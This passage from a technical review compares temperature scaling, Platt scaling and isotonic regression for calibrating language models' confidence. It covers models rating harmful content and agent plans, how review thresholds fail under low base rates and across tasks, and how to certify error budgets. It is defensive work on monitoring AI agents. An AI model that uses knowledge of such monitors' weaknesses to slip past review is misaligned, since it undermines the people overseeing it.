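| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 | 0.819 |

Half of the hypotheses were true, so a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. Before recalibration, all the models except Ibis0 did worse than that, although they ranked the hypotheses fairly well. Their probabilities were mostly too low, which an intercept can correct. For Claude Opus 5, recalibration reduced the miscalibration term of the Brier score from 0.079 to 0.002, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

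The AUROC changed by at most 0.003, and only because the two halves had slightly different maps, which made a few questions swap places.

Ibis0 is Qwen3 after further training on questions of this kind. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 shrank from 0.100 to 0.029 after recalibration. The two then had similar calibration errors, but Ibis0 was still better at ranking.

Igoe and colleagues also told the models to start from a prior of 50%. This improved calibration modestly but made the ranking worse. A team that puts its 2% base rate into the rating prompt should check whether the AUROC has fallen.

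Ranking also matters when a team decides which score to recalibrate. Hu compared stated confidence with token probabilities for six general-purpose models. For every model, stated confidence had lower raw calibration error, but token probabilities ranked the errors better. Since recalibration can fix the level of the scores but not their ranking, token probabilities are the better starting point where the vendor provides them.

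Igoe and colleagues didn't test temperature scaling or isotonic regression, so we can't rank the three methods from their results. Each of their fits used about 500 true and 500 false hypotheses, which is far more positives than most agent teams will have. If 2% of actions are harmful, a team would need about 12,750 labelled actions, including 255 harmful ones, to estimate the intercept as precisely.

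### What a balanced test set hides

Hu combined seven public safety benchmarks into a set of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Each model answered A to flag an item or B to leave it alone. Hu fitted one temperature per model to the probability of A on half the items, then measured how well the model's confidence in its verdict matched its accuracy on the other half. The results are averages over 20 random splits.

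The last two columns of the table show what share of flagged items would be harmful if half of all items were harmful, and if only 2% were. These shares are calculated from each model's published false-alarm and miss rates.

| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | Flags harmful at 50% | Flags harmful at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 83% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 77% | 6.5% |
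| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 83% | 9.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 69% | 4.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 82% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 52% | 2.2% |

Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Even perfectly calibrated confidence would show an average error of about 0.03 on 700 items, so most of the models had little error left to correct.

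But a balanced test set hides a missing intercept, which costs little there unless the model itself leans heavily towards one answer.

If 2% of items were harmful, fewer than one in ten of the items flagged by any of these models would be harmful, yet temperature scaling would still give every flagged item a probability above 50%. This assumes that the models' false-alarm and miss rates stay the same on the new population, which would need checking.

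A team could keep the fitted temperature and add the intercept correction for a balanced sample, which subtracts 3.89 from the logit. If Qwen2.5 32B gives option A a probability of 99%, dividing the logit by 5.9 lowers the probability to 69%, and the correction then lowers it to 4.3%.

That wouldn't be enough for Llama 3.1 8B, whose ratings were too high even on the balanced set, where it flagged 89% of the items when only half were harmful. It still had by far the largest error after temperature scaling. Hu didn't test Platt scaling, but its intercept, which is fitted to the labels, is the obvious way to correct a constant upward bias.

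One of the seven benchmarks comes close to testing how models rate actions. Each of its 200 items describes something a person did, and the model has to flag the immoral actions. Llama flagged nearly every acceptable action, while OLMo missed 79% of the immoral ones. Raw calibration error ranged from 0.09 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.47 for Llama. Models can disagree about described actions as much as about other content. However, judging whether an action is immoral is different from estimating the probability that it causes a defined harm.

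### Platt scaling against isotonic regression

These studies don't clearly show whether isotonic regression or Platt scaling, the two methods that can shift the overall level of the scores, is better. In Shen's 22 combinations, isotonic regression had the lower error in 12, Platt scaling in seven, and three were tied. If neither method were better, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 36% of the time, even if the combinations were independent.

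Shen nevertheless prefers Platt scaling because it keeps every confidence level distinct. Isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one.

Some of that loss occurred because the models' confidence ranked their errors poorly, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66, and isotonic regression merges levels when accuracy doesn't rise with confidence. In the running example, where the AUROC is 0.86, it merges only two of the five ratings. Given enough labels, a rater that ranks actions well should therefore lose fewer levels than Shen's models did.

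Torrielli and colleagues fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 3,000 cases, and the two methods' errors differed by at most 0.005 on the four scores shown earlier. On one experimental score, isotonic regression had an error of 0.023 and Platt scaling 0.060, presumably because Platt scaling couldn't fit the shape of the true curve. Beta calibration, which has one more parameter than Platt scaling, closed nearly all of that gap, with an error of 0.024.

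*NEXUS* is the only one of the five studies that used agents' plans, but it can't settle the question either. Its scores came from a logistic regression, its plans came from nine templates, and the researchers fitted both maps on 60 plans and tested them on 128.

| Score | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

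*NEXUS* gives the lowest ECE as a reason for choosing Platt scaling, but its table shows a slightly lower ECE for isotonic regression. The difference is 0.001, equivalent to about an eighth of one plan in a test set of 128. On a test this small, even perfectly calibrated forecasts with a Brier score of about 0.04 would have an average ECE of roughly 0.014 or more. Both methods score below that, so neither shows detectable calibration error.

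The difference in Brier scores is also too small to show which method is better. Changing the label of one plan with a forecast of 0.9 from unsafe to safe adds 0.006 to the average Brier score, twice the gap between the two maps.

The other reason *NEXUS* gives for using Platt scaling is better. Only 25 of the 128 test plans were safe. If the 60 calibration plans had the same mix, only about 12 were safe, and isotonic regression can easily overfit so few cases of the rarer outcome. However, the calibration and test plans came from the same templates, so this test would be unlikely to reveal such overfitting.

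Some of the published numbers also conflict. The training, validation and test sets add up to 491 plans, but the benchmark has only 428. In a separate test, 64 of the 103 unsafe plans had a score below 0.70 after Platt scaling. Each of these adds at least 0.3² = 0.09 to the total squared error, so the Brier score should be at least 64 × 0.09 / 128 = 0.045, but the published score is 0.041. The large improvement over the raw score is plausible, but the third decimal place is unreliable.

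### New words, tasks and prompts

Every map may perform worse in deployment than it does on random splits. Torrielli and colleagues also fitted their maps on ten of the secret words and tested them on the other ten. The next table gives the resulting calibration error for the same oracle and scores.

| Confidence score | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle states | 0.691 | 0.354 | 0.219 | 0.217 |
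| Probability of the answer word | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.128 | 0.127 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Probability among 20 listed words | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.043 |

For the stated number, the error after Platt scaling rose from 0.009 on the random split to 0.219 on new words. The oracle almost always stated 100% confidence, so its raw error of 0.691 on the new words means it was right about 31% of the time. Its accuracy over all 20 words was 41%, so it must have been right about 52% of the time on the fitting words. Platt scaling was fitted to that 52% rate, which was about 21 points too high for the new words.

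On the agreement score, Platt scaling raised the error from 0.061 to 0.094, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.033. Platt scaling's intercept can add error when it is fitted to the wrong population, and temperature scaling has no intercept. This is weak evidence for preferring temperature scaling, because it comes from a single split of 20 words and Platt scaling was far better on the stated number. For risk ratings, the bigger problem is that temperature scaling can't reach a 2% average.

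Task types play the same role for an agent as secret words do here, so holding out whole task types gives a more realistic estimate of how a calibration map will perform on a new type.

Thresholds also transfer badly between tasks. Shen chose confidence thresholds for five models on ARC, allowing errors on at most 20% of the questions a model answered itself, then applied the same thresholds to TruthfulQA. In the recalibrated version, Shen fitted a separate temperature for each task.

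| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Answered, raw | Errors, raw | Answered, recalibrated | Errors, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.8% | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.5% | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3% | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.8% | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none answered |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.9% | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

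All five models exceeded the error budget with raw confidence. For four of them, the threshold rejected almost no questions. These models made fewer errors on ARC, so a threshold that let almost everything through could meet the budget there.

Recalibrating for each task brought Gemma 3 12B close to the budget but didn't help Llama 3.1 8B, whose confidence on TruthfulQA barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, a review threshold chosen for an agent that edits documents could allow far too much harm when used for an agent that runs server commands.

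In an apparent counterexample, Igoe and colleagues trained the Ibis0 classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, where it kept 58% to 86% of the calibration improvement that training on all three gave. But they had balanced every field so that half the hypotheses were true, which made the correct average probability the same in each. Different agents are unlikely to share a base rate like that. The gains in ranking didn't carry over to the third field at all.

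Changing the prompt can also make a fitted map inaccurate. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the model's main type of error reversed in four of them. On the described actions, OLMo's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%, so a map fitted before the swap would be badly wrong after it. Rewording the instructions without swapping the letters reversed the main type of error in only one of the 12.

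Shen also reworded the prompt for three models, and accuracy changed by at most four percentage points. Recalibration still reduced the calibration error to 0.09 or less. Small changes in wording may therefore be fairly harmless, but a team that changes the order of the answer options should expect to refit its calibration map.

### A guarantee from 200 labels

Instead of trusting a threshold because it did well on the calibration set, Shen calculates a guarantee that the true error rate is within budget. The procedure has four steps:

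1. List the m distinct confidence levels in the calibration set as candidate thresholds.
2. For each one, count the n questions at or above it and the k of those that the model got wrong.
3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the true error rate, an exact limit for yes/no outcomes, at a confidence of 1 − 0.05/m.
4. Choose the lowest threshold whose limit is within the budget. If there is none, send every question to a human.

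Dividing the 5% by m keeps the overall chance of a false guarantee at 5% or less, no matter how the labels influence the choice. The guarantee also requires new questions to come from the same population as the calibration set.

With an error budget of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations received a threshold. Qwen2.5 14B could answer 99.8% of the ARC questions with a test error rate of 8.1%, and 43.6% of the TruthfulQA questions with a test error rate of 14.2%. Qwen2.5 7B could answer 93.3% of the ARC questions with an error rate of 10.8%. No model received a threshold with an error budget of 10%.

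Much of this caution comes from the small calibration set. With 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answers all 200 calibration questions meets the 20% budget only if it gets at most 24 wrong, and the 10% budget only if it gets at most eight wrong. Even Qwen2.5 14B on ARC would be expected to get about 16 wrong, too many for the 10% budget.

Chance also affects whether a model near the limit receives a threshold. Gemma 3 12B was slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B on the ARC test questions, but only Qwen2.5 7B received one.

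Much lower budgets require far more labels. If a team with five possible ratings wanted to guarantee that fewer than 0.1% of unreviewed actions are harmful, it would need about 4,600 unreviewed actions in its calibration set, even if none of them were harmful.

Shen uses the same 200 questions to fit the Platt map and to choose the threshold. This is valid because a strictly increasing map doesn't change which groups of questions a threshold can select for answering. The raw confidences determine those groups without the labels, so the correction for m thresholds covers every choice the labels could lead to.

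This argument fails for isotonic regression because its plateaus depend on the labels. Suppose it merges 20 levels into five. A team that corrected for only five thresholds would calculate each limit at 99% confidence instead of 99.75%, even though isotonic regression had used the labels to select those five from 20 possibilities. The correction would be too weak, so Shen certifies only Platt maps.

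A complete exclusion is stricter than necessary if each plateau starts at a confidence level found in the calibration set. Any threshold on the isotonic forecasts then selects the same questions as some threshold on the raw confidences, so correcting for all 20 raw levels would restore the guarantee.
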